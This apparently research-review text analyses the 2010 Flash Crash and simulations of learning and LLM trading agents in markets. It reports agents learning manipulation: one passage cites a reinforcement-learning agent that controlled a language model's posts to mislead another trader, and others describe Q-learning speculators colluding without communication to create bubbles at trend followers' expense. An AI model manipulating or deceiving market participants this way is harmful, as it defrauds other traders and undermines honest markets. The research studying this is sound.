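| Were prices chaotic? | For some parameter values | Half an hour of data cannot settle it |

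The fund traded in the E-mini market, but it was selling to protect shares it owned, not because of a rule about E-mini prices. To a model of that market, such an order is an outside shock. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, simulates a crisis with an outside shock and one without. Ordinary traders in this market place limit orders around a reference price,

φ·v + (1 − φ)·m,

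where v is the fundamental value and m is the current price. Suppose the value is $100 and the price drops to $95. If φ is 1, new orders still centre on $100 and pull the price back. If φ is 0.1, they centre on $95.50 and hardly pull at all. The market also contains trend followers, and investors who bought with borrowed money and have to sell if the price falls too far.

When φ was 1, a burst of outside selling pushed these investors past their borrowing limits 89 times. They stayed within their limits after the selling stopped, and the price returned to value. When φ was 0 and there was no outside selling, they breached their limits more than 16,000 times over the whole run, and one side of the order book was empty 66% of the time. The E-mini's quick recovery looks more like the first case, but it isn't conclusive, because crises that arise without outside selling in this model also come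 in short bursts when φ is low but not zero. Novotny also tested outside selling only with φ at 1, whereas most of the E-mini's buyers had left by 2:45.

Trend following explains little of the selling that can be traced to a motive. The fund sold without regard to price, and before the pause it sold far more than high-frequency traders sold to reduce their holdings. Some of the other net sellers probably had stop orders, which are the simplest form of trend following because they sell when the price has fallen. It is unclear how much of the total selling came from these orders.

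The shape of the price path also differs from the cycles in Brock and Hommes's market, where the price drifts slowly away from value and then returns quickly. The E-mini instead moved away quickly and returned slowly, falling more than 5% in four and a half minutes and taking 23 minutes to recover. Its earlier level is a reasonable estimate of its value because the price returned nearly to that level. Traders who correct a price too late would also be expected to push it past its value and start another swing, but no second swing of that size followed.

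Switching is also hard to find in the records. Many market makers stopped trading because they feared losses or bad data, whereas traders in an adaptive belief model switch to another rule because it has recently earned more.

It is hard to test the Flash Crash for chaos, mainly because the data contain only one crash. Estimating a Lyapunov exponent from market data requires comparing similar stretches of prices. Sansone and Garofalo could run their own equations for 9,035 days, whereas *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"* (Lee, Cheng and Koh, 2011) had 1,794 E-mini prices from 2:30 to 3:00 p.m., about one per second. A record for every millisecond would give 1.8 million prices, but they would still cover only one crash.

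The time scale doesn't match the Flash Crash either. Tiny differences in Sansone and Garofalo's main simulation double about every 2.8 days. In half an hour of a 6.5-hour trading day, they would grow by about 2%.

### A loop through trading volume

At its 9% rate, the fund's program would try to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which traders exchanged 10,000. If volume rose to 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even if the extra 40,000 were the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' warning that in volatile times, high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

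The program's own sales also add to the volume it measures. Suppose other business comes to W contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale. Total volume is then W + k·s, where s is the program's sales. Setting s to 9% of that total gives

s = 0.09·W / (1 − 0.09·k).

With W at 10,000, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute if the first buyers keep them (k = 1), and about 1,960 if each contract changes hands six times (k = 6). Above k = 11.1 there is no steady rate, and the program sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts.

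The fund's program did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, or 6,700 a minute. But by then the price was mostly rising. A trend follower would have stopped selling, but this program sold faster whenever trading was busy, whichever way the price was moving. A fall in price would therefore speed up its selling, and so deepen the fall, only if the fall also increased trading.

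The timing was similar when high-frequency traders rapidly passed contracts to one another just before the pause. They traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, which would have led the program to sell about 2,400 more over the following minute. But the exchange halted trading one second later, so most of these extra sales must have come after the low. The loop can explain some of the selling pressure during the fall, but not the last plunge.

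### Buyers who left and buyers who came late

In a second feedback loop, buyers withdrew as the price fell, so each new sale moved the price further. Offers to buy E-minis shrank 46-fold between 2:30 and 2:45. Farmer and Joshi's formula would represent this as a collapse in λ, the market's liquidity, but their model keeps λ constant. Sansone and Garofalo's model also keeps it constant, and its market maker fills every order however far the price has moved. When liquidity shrinks as the price falls, steady selling makes the price fall faster and faster, even without trend followers.

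The shortage of buyers began before the fund started selling. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart*, his 2010 statement on the regulators' report, that there was "no one culprit" and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

A different family of models fits these facts better. Kirilenko and colleagues point to one by Huang and Wang (2008), in which market makers have to pay to stay in the market continuously, so they keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden wave of sell orders. When one comes, the price has to drop far enough to attract other buyers. This drop doesn't depend on bad news, trend followers or old prices. Consistent with the model, the E-mini's high-frequency traders and market makers took on only a small part of the selling. A related model by Weill (2007) fits less well, because its intermediaries wait until the price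 has dropped and buy during the recovery, whereas the real ones were already buying during the fall.

Technical delays occurred but were probably a secondary cause. Lee and colleagues recount that in the minutes before 2:40, two exchanges stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, because it had repeatedly taken more than a second to respond. Some buyers and sellers of shares could then no longer reach each other, and doubts about the accuracy of prices gave market makers another reason to stop trading. However, the E-mini trades on only one exchange, so slow links between share exchanges cannot directly explain why it fell.

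The delay among long-term buyers, whose purchases matched the selling only during the recovery, probably mattered more. If they had arrived ten minutes earlier, the price would probably have fallen much less.

### Rebuilding the crash in a simulator

A large sell order can cause a crash and recovery even in a stable market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) gives an example from a simulated market designed for testing LLM agents, before any of those agents trade. For every dollar that a $100 share is underpriced, value traders buy 80 shares a second. A program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes sells about 733 a second, so the price has to fall by about $9.17 before value traders will buy that many. The paper reports that the simulated price fell 9.2% and recovered within minutes. The 
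depth of the crash depends on the size and speed of the sale and on how strongly value traders respond to underpricing.

*High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2022) simulates the E-mini market in much more detail, in steps of a tenth of a second. Fundamentalists, slow and fast trend followers, random traders and market makers trade through an order book. A market maker who reaches an inventory limit stops quoting, sells off its contracts and then pauses. Gao and colleagues fitted most of the settings to prices from the morning of 6 May and added a program that sells 9% of trading volume from 2:30 p.m.

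In the simulation, market makers absorb the first sales, and the price falls 2.6% in 11 minutes. Many then reach their inventory limits and start selling to one another, and the price drops another 4.2% in under two minutes to 1,053.5, close to the real low of 1,056. But the simulated fund sells 120,000 contracts, 60% more than the real one. Gao and colleagues also adjusted the inventory limits and the fundamentalists' trading frequency to get a realistic crash, so the close match is not a successful prediction.

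Their experiments are more informative, since they changed one setting at a time:

- **Selling rate.** Raising the program's share of volume deepens the crash up to about 5%. Beyond that the depth hardly changes, because the total to be sold is fixed and fundamentalists buy it once the price is low enough. In this model, 9% is no worse than 5%.
- **Inventory limits.** The crash is deepest when each market maker can hold about 8,000 contracts. With smaller limits they have less to dump, and with much larger ones they can absorb the fund's sales. Since all the real intermediaries together held at most 6,000, the simulation may rely on more dumping than took place.
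- **Fundamentalists' speed.** These traders normally act once every ten seconds. If they can act every tenth of a second, like the market makers, the crash shrinks to a small shock.

The last experiment changed both how quickly fundamentalists could buy and how much, so although its result seems to support the idea that slow correction causes crashes, it can't isolate the effect of speed. Gao and colleagues left each fundamentalist's probability of ordering at a given price gap unchanged, so giving them 100 times as many chances to trade also let them buy up to 100 times as much. A fairer test would hold their total buying constant and change only its speed. The experiments also left the number and strength of trend followers unchanged, so they can't show whether the crash requires trend followers.

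*An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier simulation with simpler, "zero-intelligence" traders, which follow basic random rules and do not plan. They fall into several classes, which differ in how fast they send orders and where in the order book they place them. According to Gao and colleagues, the model reproduces the rough shape of the crash, but the paper does not analyse in detail who traded or how the order book emptied. The result suggests that sophisticated strategies are not needed to produce such a crash, though a rough resemblance in price is weak evidence about the cause.

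*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) does combine trend following with switching. Its market has 100 fast traders and 10,000 slow ones, who switch between fundamentalist and trend-following rules using the same logit formula as in Brock and Hommes. The model includes no large sell order. Flash crashes, defined as falls of at least 5% that reverse within 30 minutes, occurred 8.8 times per run on average with the fast traders and never without them.

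The fast traders in this model do not follow trends. Each trades when the last price change exceeds its own threshold, set between 0 and 20%, and is equally likely to buy or sell. After a 1% move, about five of the 100 trade, and there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five sell. Their large orders also widen the gap between the best buy and sell offers, so a one-sided burst can move the price a long way. After a 10% fall, about 50 trade, and their purchases and sales nearly balance, which helps the price recover. The slow traders mostly buy during the crashes.

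This is good evidence that switching between trend following and value trading is not enough to cause a flash crash in this simulated market. It's weaker evidence about real high-frequency traders, who did not choose sides at random. The model also produces far too many crashes, nearly three per US trading day. If the fast traders leave unfilled orders in the book for 20 minutes instead of one, the number drops to one per 1,200-minute run, or about one every three trading days, but the average crash lasts 24 minutes instead of 14.

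Simulations give different results on high-frequency trading. *Post Flash Crash Recovery*, by Veryzhenko and Oriol, describes a simulation in which a crash becomes more likely as the number of high-frequency traders grows. Lee and colleagues found no direct link. Their simulated market has an index and three shares, each share traded on two exchanges. Its traders include 27 trend followers, 18 random traders and nine arbitrageurs. Replacing continuous trading with periodic auctions, which removes the advantage of speed, made no obvious difference to stability.

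Lee and colleagues blame the crash on strategies that react in the same way to the same market data, and on exchanges that slow trading while prices are falling. But the design of their simulation builds in much of that result. Four agents are programmed to start selling once the larger exchange slows down, and three more sell heavily when a share has lost 40% of its value. The number of trend followers stays the same throughout, although in an earlier study by the same team, orders piled up on one side of the market once trend followers exceeded a threshold between 60% and 80% of participants. The timing on 6 May also counts against slowdowns as the trigger. For the three shares whose times Lee and colleagues list, the New York exchange slowed trading only after the E-mini had hit its low.

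Novotny's market tests the effect of trend followers more directly. When traders place their limit orders around fundamental value, the market stays calm even if 30% of orders follow the trend and borrowing is heavy. It becomes unstable when traders no longer place those limit orders around value. An earlier paper in the same series found that when market makers all withdraw together, the order book thins, but this alone does not start a crisis. This evidence suggests that the fund's order and the lack of buyers mattered in combination, and that trend followers at most added to the fall.

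### The crash as an analogy for AI

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses the Flash Crash as an example of destabilising dynamics, in which automated agents react to one another and set off feedback loops. The crash supports that general point. As instructed, the fund's program sold 9% of trading volume and market makers' programs shut down after extreme price moves. Testing any of these programs alone would not have revealed what they would do together.

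The selling program in the Flash Crash in effect treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but that sign failed when other programs were producing the volume. An AI agent could make the same mistake with any signal that other agents generate, such as prices, order flow or posts about a company. Many market makers also shut down at about the same time, without needing to copy one another, because they had similar safety rules and saw the same price moves. Agents built on one language model could also react in similar ways at the same time, because they share a model.

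The comparison is much weaker as evidence about learning. People wrote the rules that these programs followed, and as far as the record shows, the programs did not learn during the event. High-frequency traders kept to their normal trading pattern during the fall, as one would expect from fixed rules, although trading records do not reveal the code. Some firms may have used machine learning beforehand to choose their settings. The crash does not show whether an agent rewarded for profit would learn to follow trends, or whether a language model would recognise a one-cent share price as absurd.

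People also made some of the important decisions. The fund chose not to use a slower method, which it had used before and which took account of price. Staff at market-making firms decided when to restart their systems. An AI agent given the whole task might make either decision better or worse than people did. It might also be too slow to affect the steepest part of such a fall. The E-mini lost its last 1.7% in 14 seconds, so an LLM agent that needed 30 seconds to answer would have sent its order after the pause, based on prices from before the plunge.

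## Do trading agents trained by trial and error destabilise simulated markets?

In recent simulations, agents trained by reinforcement learning have withdrawn their money from a healthy fund and created bubbles at the expense of trend followers. The results look more like shared mistakes and manipulation than like the cycles and chaos of the adaptive belief models.

### From rewards to a trading rule

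Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes a common form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every action in every situation it can recognise, such as buying when the price has just risen. After each action, it updates the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α)·old estimate + α·payoff.

The learning rate α is the weight on the latest experience. If α is 0.1, a payoff of 2 raises an estimate of 1 to 1.1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to test alternatives. These random trials become rarer during training, and the finished table of estimates is the agent's trading rule.

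Traders in an adaptive belief model also move towards whatever has been profitable, but they choose from rules that the modeller wrote, and they can see what each rule would have earned even if they didn't use it. A Q-learning agent starts without a rule and may end up following trends in some situations and trading against them in others. It learns only about the actions it takes, so after a run of bad luck it can avoid a good action indefinitely.

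### Withdrawals from a healthy fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, put such agents in charge of investments in a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them decide at the same time whether to withdraw or stay. An investor who withdraws receives 1. To pay that out, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and those who stay bear the loss. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

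2θ·(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing.

When θ is 0.7, staying pays 1.40 if nobody else withdraws but only 0.92 if all 29 others do, so each investor is better off doing what the others do. In theory, then, either everyone stays or everyone withdraws. Whatever the others do, withdrawing is better when θ is below 0.5 and staying is better when it is above about 0.77.

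Anand and colleagues also ran a version with default risk. The fund succeeds with probability θ, in which case its remaining assets double. If it fails, it pays nothing to investors who stayed. The average payoff is the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should not change their behaviour.

| Fund's condition (θ) | Theory | Q-learning, no default risk | Q-learning, default risk | LLM agents, either version |
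|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All withdraw | All withdraw | All withdraw | All withdraw |
| 0.5 to 0.56 | Either outcome | All withdraw | Nearly all withdraw | Split |
| 0.56 to 0.77 | Either outcome | All stay | Nearly all withdraw | Split |
| 0.77 to 0.85 | All stay | All stay | Most withdraw | All stay |
| Above 0.85 | All stay | All stay | Most stay | All stay |

Without default risk, the Q-learning agents all switched between withdrawing and staying at a θ of about 0.56, the point at which an investor would switch if she expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin. With default risk, most of them still withdrew at θ = 0.8. Those who withdrew received 1 each, but they could have averaged 1.60 if everyone had stayed.

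The cause is the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burnt by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Each default cuts an agent's estimate of the payoff for staying by 10%, since α is 0.1. At θ = 0.8, five defaults in a row cut the estimate from 1.60 to 0.94. This is below the certain payoff of 1 for withdrawing, so the agent starts to withdraw. Any five given decisions to stay at this θ have only a 1 in 3,125 chance of all ending in default, but training lasts 500,000 rounds, or about 20,000 for each of the 25 values of θ if they are equally likely.

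After that, only a random trial can correct the mistake, and by the end of training the agents act at random less than 1% of the time. The others' withdrawals also make the mistake harder to correct. An agent that stays while all 29 others leave receives 1.31 if the fund succeeds, which raises its estimate only from 0.94 to 0.98.

In a shorter article, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand and colleagues call the result a "lose-lose" equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 0.77 it is a coordination failure, because withdrawing is sensible if everyone else withdraws. Above 0.77 it is a learning error, because an agent would do better by staying even if all the others left. The agents' responses are correlated because they use the same algorithm and a default hits everyone who stayed. This is not herding, since the agents do not observe one another's choices.

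In further experiments, the fund pays 0.75 instead of nothing after a default and slightly reduces its payout after a success, which keeps the average payoff the same. At θ = 0.8, for example, investors who all stay receive 1.81 or 0.75 instead of 2 or 0. With this smaller loss, the point at which agents stop withdrawing drops by about 0.2, to below 0.77, so they no longer withdraw when staying is clearly better.

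Slower learning delays the run. At θ = 0.8, agents at every learning rate first learn to stay. All those with high rates later withdraw, but the slowest learners are still staying when the simulation ends. Anand and colleagues expect the slow learners would eventually withdraw too. They argue that agents who kept experimenting at a constant rate would estimate the payoffs more accurately, but reject constant experimentation as unrealistic because experiments cost money. A trading firm could still avoid much of the problem by training its agents on average payoffs or giving them the odds of default.

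The LLM agents did know the odds, because Anand and colleagues gave 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a reasoning model from 2025, the payoff formula and the value of θ. The copies calculated average payoffs correctly, so default risk made almost no difference. When θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, they split despite sharing a model and a prompt, because some expected the others to stay and some expected them to leave or had no firm expectation.

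Anand and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of AI, but the two types also had different information. The LLM agents read the formula and decided once, while the Q-learning agents had to learn the payoffs by losing money. The game also has no share price, so unlike the forecasting experiments with language models, it can't show whether an LLM agent would extrapolate a trend.

Giving each investor a slightly different estimate of θ changed both results. The LLM agents then expected one another to withdraw below a common threshold (about 0.57 in theory) and behaved much as theory predicts. The Q-learning agents withdrew too often when the estimates were imprecise. Without default risk, however, some stayed while others left, so the differences in information prevented a complete run, much as varied delays stop traders from all correcting a price at the wrong time.

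### Creating a trend for others to follow

Bad luck can also push learning agents into profitable behaviour. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few Q-learning speculators have information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on it, the price moves quickly and little profit is left. They earn more as a group by trading cautiously, and they learned to do so without communicating when the market had little noise or a lot, but not when it had a moderate amount.

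According to Goldstein, when there is little noise, the agents learn that if one of them trades heavily, it pushes the price past a threshold and the others start trading heavily too. When there is a lot of noise, they give up heavy trading after a few bad experiences. This resembles the hot stove effect in the fund, but here the shared mistake makes the agents richer. Both kinds of collusion make prices less informative and the market less liquid, but neither creates a bubble.

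Bubbles appear in a later paper by the same three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) evidently covers this research. The paper's speculators can plan, meaning they anticipate how today's trades will affect later opportunities. They trade alongside trend followers and with arbitrageurs who have limited means to correct the price. When the asset's value rises, the speculators buy together and push the price above the new value. Trend followers then buy, and the speculators sell to them. The price then falls in what Goldstein calls a "crash-like reversal".

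A simplified example shows why the speculators need trend followers. Suppose an asset is worth $100, and every 1,000 shares of net buying raise its price by $1. Trend followers buy 500 shares for each dollar of the last price rise and sell 500 for each dollar of the last fall.

| Period | Speculators | Trend followers | Price at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buy 2,000 | – | $102.00 |
| 2 | – | buy 1,000 | $103.00 |
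| 3 | sell 2,000 | buy 500 | $101.50 |
| 4 | – | sell 750 | $100.75 |
| 5 | – | sell 375 | $100.38 |

If orders trade halfway between the opening and closing price of each period, the speculators buy at $101, sell at $102.25 and gain $2,500. By the time the price is back at $100, the trend followers have lost the same amount. Without trend followers, the speculators would earn nothing, because they would push the price up to $102 and back down to $100, buying and selling at an average of $101.

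The speculators buy before the trend starts and sell near the top, so they are not trend followers. They make the market unstable by giving trend followers a trend to act on. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1990 that rational speculators could profit in this way. The new finding is that learning algorithms can discover the strategy without anyone programming it and coordinate on it without communicating.

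Coordination is difficult because each speculator is tempted to sell before the others once the price is high. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who stops cooperating. The simulated agents manage to coordinate by using rules that respond to price thresholds, as in the collusion experiments. They adopt the destabilising strategy when trend following is strong. Simpler Q-learning agents, which react to past outcomes without planning, do not produce the same pattern.

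Goldstein, who describes both papers as works in progress, argues that such results are credible for real markets because algorithms, unlike people, do not know whether they are in an experiment. But the traders around them may behave differently in a real market. In an adaptive belief model, for example, trend followers who kept losing money to speculators would switch to other rules, leaving the speculators fewer of them to exploit.

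Learning agents can also manipulate traders who act on information other than prices. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, describes a reinforcement-learning agent that traded while controlling a language model's posts on a simulated social network. The agent learned to mislead another trader who acted on the sentiment of those posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

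### A bonus for following trends

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. The "herd-follower" follows trends because the researchers give it a bonus for holding more after the price has risen and less after it has fallen. The "manipulator" earns a bonus for trading often, and the "rational" agent is penalised for volatility and frequent trading. The herd-follower sees only prices, not other traders, so it is a trend follower rather than a herding trader in the strict sense.

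Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, while manipulators had the fewest and longest. An agent was under stress when its own strategy lost more than 2% in an hour. This does not measure the agent's effect on the market, because each agent traded alone against recorded prices that it could not move.

The study is also a pilot, and the researchers judged the length of the episodes by looking at charts. They describe a method with five training runs for each set-up, but introduce the results as coming from a single run. Two of the "rational" agents learned to hold nothing.

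In a theoretical follow-up, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) attributes the shortness of the episodes to the size of the agents' trades. An agent can hold a full position, half a position or nothing. If it sells half after every fall, it is out of the market after two falls and can't lose any more. This only partly explains the pilot, because the proof assumes that agents react to the latest hour's price change, while the pilot's herd-followers relied mostly on changes over four and 24 hours. Long episodes were unlikely anyway, because the market itself never fell by more than 2% an hour for more than four hours in a row.

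### When learning agents join the trend

The follow-up also models how trend followers affect a market when their orders move the price. Each period's return is random news plus a push in the direction of the last price move. If the push equals one standard deviation of the news, a fall is followed by another fall 84% of the time. If contrarians dominate, the push goes the other way and this happens 16% of the time. Falls therefore last 6.3 periods on average with trend followers and 1.2 with contrarians, although volatility is identical in the two markets. Trend followers together prolong the market's fall, even though each one's own losses can be brief.

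Aldridge then adds traders who care only about profit. They can trade with the last price move, trade against it or stay out, and they learn from their earnings. Trading against the move always loses money on average, because the trend followers' next orders are predictable and no fundamental value pulls the price back. In one example, if 15% of these traders start by joining the trend, almost all end up staying out. If 40% start by joining, 98% end up joining, and the average run of falling prices lengthens from 2.6 periods to 3.6.

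The outcome depends on the starting point because each trader who joins makes price moves more likely to continue, which makes joining more profitable for the rest. In Hogg and Huberman's computing system, by contrast, crowding reduces the reward. But the starting point matters only if the trading fee falls within a narrow range. In the example the fee is 0.20, where 1 is the size of a typical piece of news. Below about 0.185 everyone would eventually join the trend, and above about 0.216 nobody would.

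Market makers who earn a spread for taking the other side can shorten the falls. In the example without profit-seeking traders, they reduce the average length of a fall from 2.6 periods to 2.0. But they all leave at once when the number of traders joining the trend passes a threshold, and they return only after that number has dropped well below the threshold. This sudden exit is closer to the withdrawal of buyers in the Flash Crash than to a price cycle.

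### Cycles, mistakes and rewards

None of these experiments produced chaos or the repeating cycles of Brock and Hommes's market. In the fund, Q-learning agents drift from staying to withdrawing and seldom return. The planning speculators' bubble ends with the price back at its fundamental value, and another begins only if they find a new opportunity. Aldridge's runs of falling prices end when good news happens to outweigh the trend followers' selling. Neither Anand and colleagues nor Aldridge tested whether a longer delay between a price and a trade makes the market less stable.

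The pilot's results depend most on the reward its designers chose. Aldridge shows that a large enough bonus makes buying after a rise an agent's best choice even if it expects to lose money. The pilot therefore can't show whether agents would follow trends without the bonus. The agents in the fund and the planning experiments pursued only financial gain, and those results depend more on the setting. The fund's agents went wrong only when losses were large and rare, and the speculators needed strong trend followers to exploit.

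Aldridge's profit-seeking traders provide the best evidence that learning can create trend followers without a special bonus. But trend followers had to be in the market already, and the traders learned which of three ready-made rules to use, which makes them similar to traders in an adaptive belief model. Market data do not yet confirm the effect. In the pilot's cryptocurrency prices, one hour's return was almost unrelated to the next, so the data gave no clear sign that trend followers outweighed contrarians at that time scale.

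## Do language models become trend followers and create bubbles?

Some language models follow trends and create large bubbles in laboratory markets, while others keep the price at its fundamental value. At least two can do either, depending on which other models are in the market. Language models read much the same instructions as human volunteers and answer with a forecast or an order, so experimenters can compare them directly with people. The profit-seeking traders in Aldridge's model instead choose from a list of ready-made rules.

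### Six people and a share worth 60

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, asked groups of six people to forecast a share price for 50 periods. The share pays an average dividend of 3 guilders a period and a bank account pays 5% interest, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. Each person advises a pension fund, which buys more shares when the forecast is higher. A computer does the trading and sets the price:

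p(t) = [average forecast of p(t+1) + 3] / 1.05.

This is Brock and Hommes's pricing equation with people in place of the forecasting rules. The price is 60 if all six forecast 60 and 98.1 if all six forecast 100, so a high forecast nearly comes true if everyone shares it. The participants do not know the equation and cannot see one another's forecasts. They earn more the closer their forecast is to the price, and nothing if they miss by 7 or more.

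When they forecast the price for period t+1, the latest price they know is from period t−1. This two-period lead lets trend following amplify price changes. Suppose the last two prices were 64 and 66. A straight line through them reaches 70 two periods later. If everyone forecasts 70, the next price is 69.5, so a rise of 2 leads to a rise of 3.5. If they keep extrapolating this way, the following prices are 75.8, 87.0 and 106.9.

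More generally, suppose everyone forecasts the last price plus g times the last price change. The price returns to 60 if g is below 1.05 and moves further and further away if g is above 1.05. Extending the last price change in a straight line for two periods means g = 2, which is well above 1.05.

Bubbles formed in five of the six human markets, and the highest price averaged about 790. Hommes and colleagues attribute the bubbles to trend chasing. The crashes are harder to interpret because the experiment rejects forecasts above 1,000, which participants discover only if they try to enter one. When all six participants in a market forecast 1,000, the price is 955 and cannot rise further. Trend followers then see the price level off and fall, and lower their forecasts. The experimenters' limit can therefore start a crash even if no trader goes back to forecasting the fundamental value.

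### Fifteen models in the same market

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, including Hommes, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 language models, using six copies of one model in each market. The paper counts a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods in a row. The table shows the human markets and ten of the models.

| Forecasters | Markets | Markets with a bubble | Average highest price | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
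|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 5 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 17 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 20 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 6 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 6 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 6 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0 | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0 | 66 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6 | 0 | 60 | – | – |
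| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0 | 60 | – | – |

Five models formed bubbles, and three stayed at or very near 60. The other seven never formed a bubble, but at least 79% of their agents made systematically wrong forecasts. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results overall, although its bubbles grew more than twice as fast as the human ones and took longer to collapse.

The gap between price and value can grow even when forecasters make no mistakes. If everyone expects it to grow by 5% a period, the pricing equation makes it grow at that rate, which economists call a rational bubble. Most of the bubbles grew significantly faster than that, including four of the five human ones and 95% of Qwen3-14B's.

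Only one of the six bubbles for OpenAI's o3 passed this test, but the test probably had too few observations to detect a rise as sudden as o3's. Its price climbed from near its fundamental value to 810 in about eight periods, whereas growth of 5% a period would have enlarged the gap between price and value by only about half in that time.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of moderate ability that extrapolate strongly. Weaker models don't extrapolate strongly enough, and stronger ones calculate that the share is worth 60. This explanation is based on the same 15 models it is meant to explain, so it needs testing on others.

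Saxena and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-14B provide better evidence, because they changed one thing at a time. All 20 markets formed bubbles when the model's step-by-step reasoning was switched on, and none of 40 did when it was switched off. They then left the reasoning off and told the agents to look for curves in the price, such as steady percentage growth. About half of 40 markets formed bubbles. Stronger extrapolation therefore causes bubbles in this model, and reasoning can make a market less stable if the agents use it to find trends.

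### One agent of each kind

Saxena and colleagues also ran a market with six different models. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always form bubbles on their own. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini stay at or near 60. Google's Gemma and R1-Llama, a small DeepSeek model, make biased forecasts but form no bubbles.

Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs. In six of those runs, the price was relatively calm for the first 25 periods and became volatile later. In another 15 runs, the price stayed calm throughout. Outcomes still varied when the models' answers were less random, and bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs at the lowest randomness setting.

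Two bold extrapolators would usually be too few to cause this. If the other agents keep forecasting 60, agents who continue a straight line can drive the price away from value only if they make up more than 52.5% of the market, or at least four of the six. Some of the others must have joined them, and the peak prices confirm it. Saxena and colleagues observed prices well above 657, which is roughly the highest the price could go if Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both kept forecasting 60.

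Near such a threshold, a few high forecasts early on may lead enough agents to follow the trend for a bubble to form, while a few cautious ones may let the price settle. But Saxena and colleagues tested only one mixture of six different models. When they put five Qwen3-14B agents with one agent of another type, every run formed a bubble.

### Giving up on fundamental value

In those five-to-one markets, when the sixth agent was Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini, it began by forecasting 60 and later switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini blended the two approaches before relying on extrapolation alone. Gemini-3-Flash tried to work out what the other agents would forecast and used that to predict the price.

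The payment rule gave the agents good reason to switch. An agent that keeps forecasting 60 earns nothing once the price passes 67, even if it is right that the share is overpriced. Unlike Brock and Hommes's fundamentalists, these agents only forecast and cannot bet against an overpriced share, so their best strategy is to predict what the other agents will forecast.

Saxena and colleagues compare this to the switching in adaptive belief models. The agents' forecasts and stated reasons support the comparison, but they do not show that the agents switch at the rate given by the logit formula, or what their intensity of choice would be.

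The sixth agent also affected the shape of the bubble. Earnings in the table are points per period, with a maximum of 1,300.

| Sixth agent | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve | Its earnings | Average earnings of the five Qwen3-14B agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 | 388 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 | 406 |

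Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash made the market more volatile and GPT-5 Mini made it less so. GPT-5 Mini clearly slowed the rise in price. Gemini-3-Flash barely changed it but hastened the collapse, which makes price moves sharper but shortens the time the share is badly overpriced. One agent has limited influence, because raising its forecast by 100 raises the price by only about 16.

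### Had the models read about the experiment?

Hommes and colleagues published their results in 2008, so descriptions of the experiment may be in the models' training data. Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from. Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 identified the paper. Gemini-2.5-Flash did not, but correctly guessed the main result. During the experiment, Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the pricing equation, which was not in its instructions.

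The stable results are harder to interpret because all three models that stayed at or near 60 recognised either the experiment or its result. They may have recalled the fundamental value instead of calculating it, but the calculation is easy (3 divided by 0.05). Prior knowledge did not always lead to stability, since o3 also recognised the paper and formed a bubble every time.

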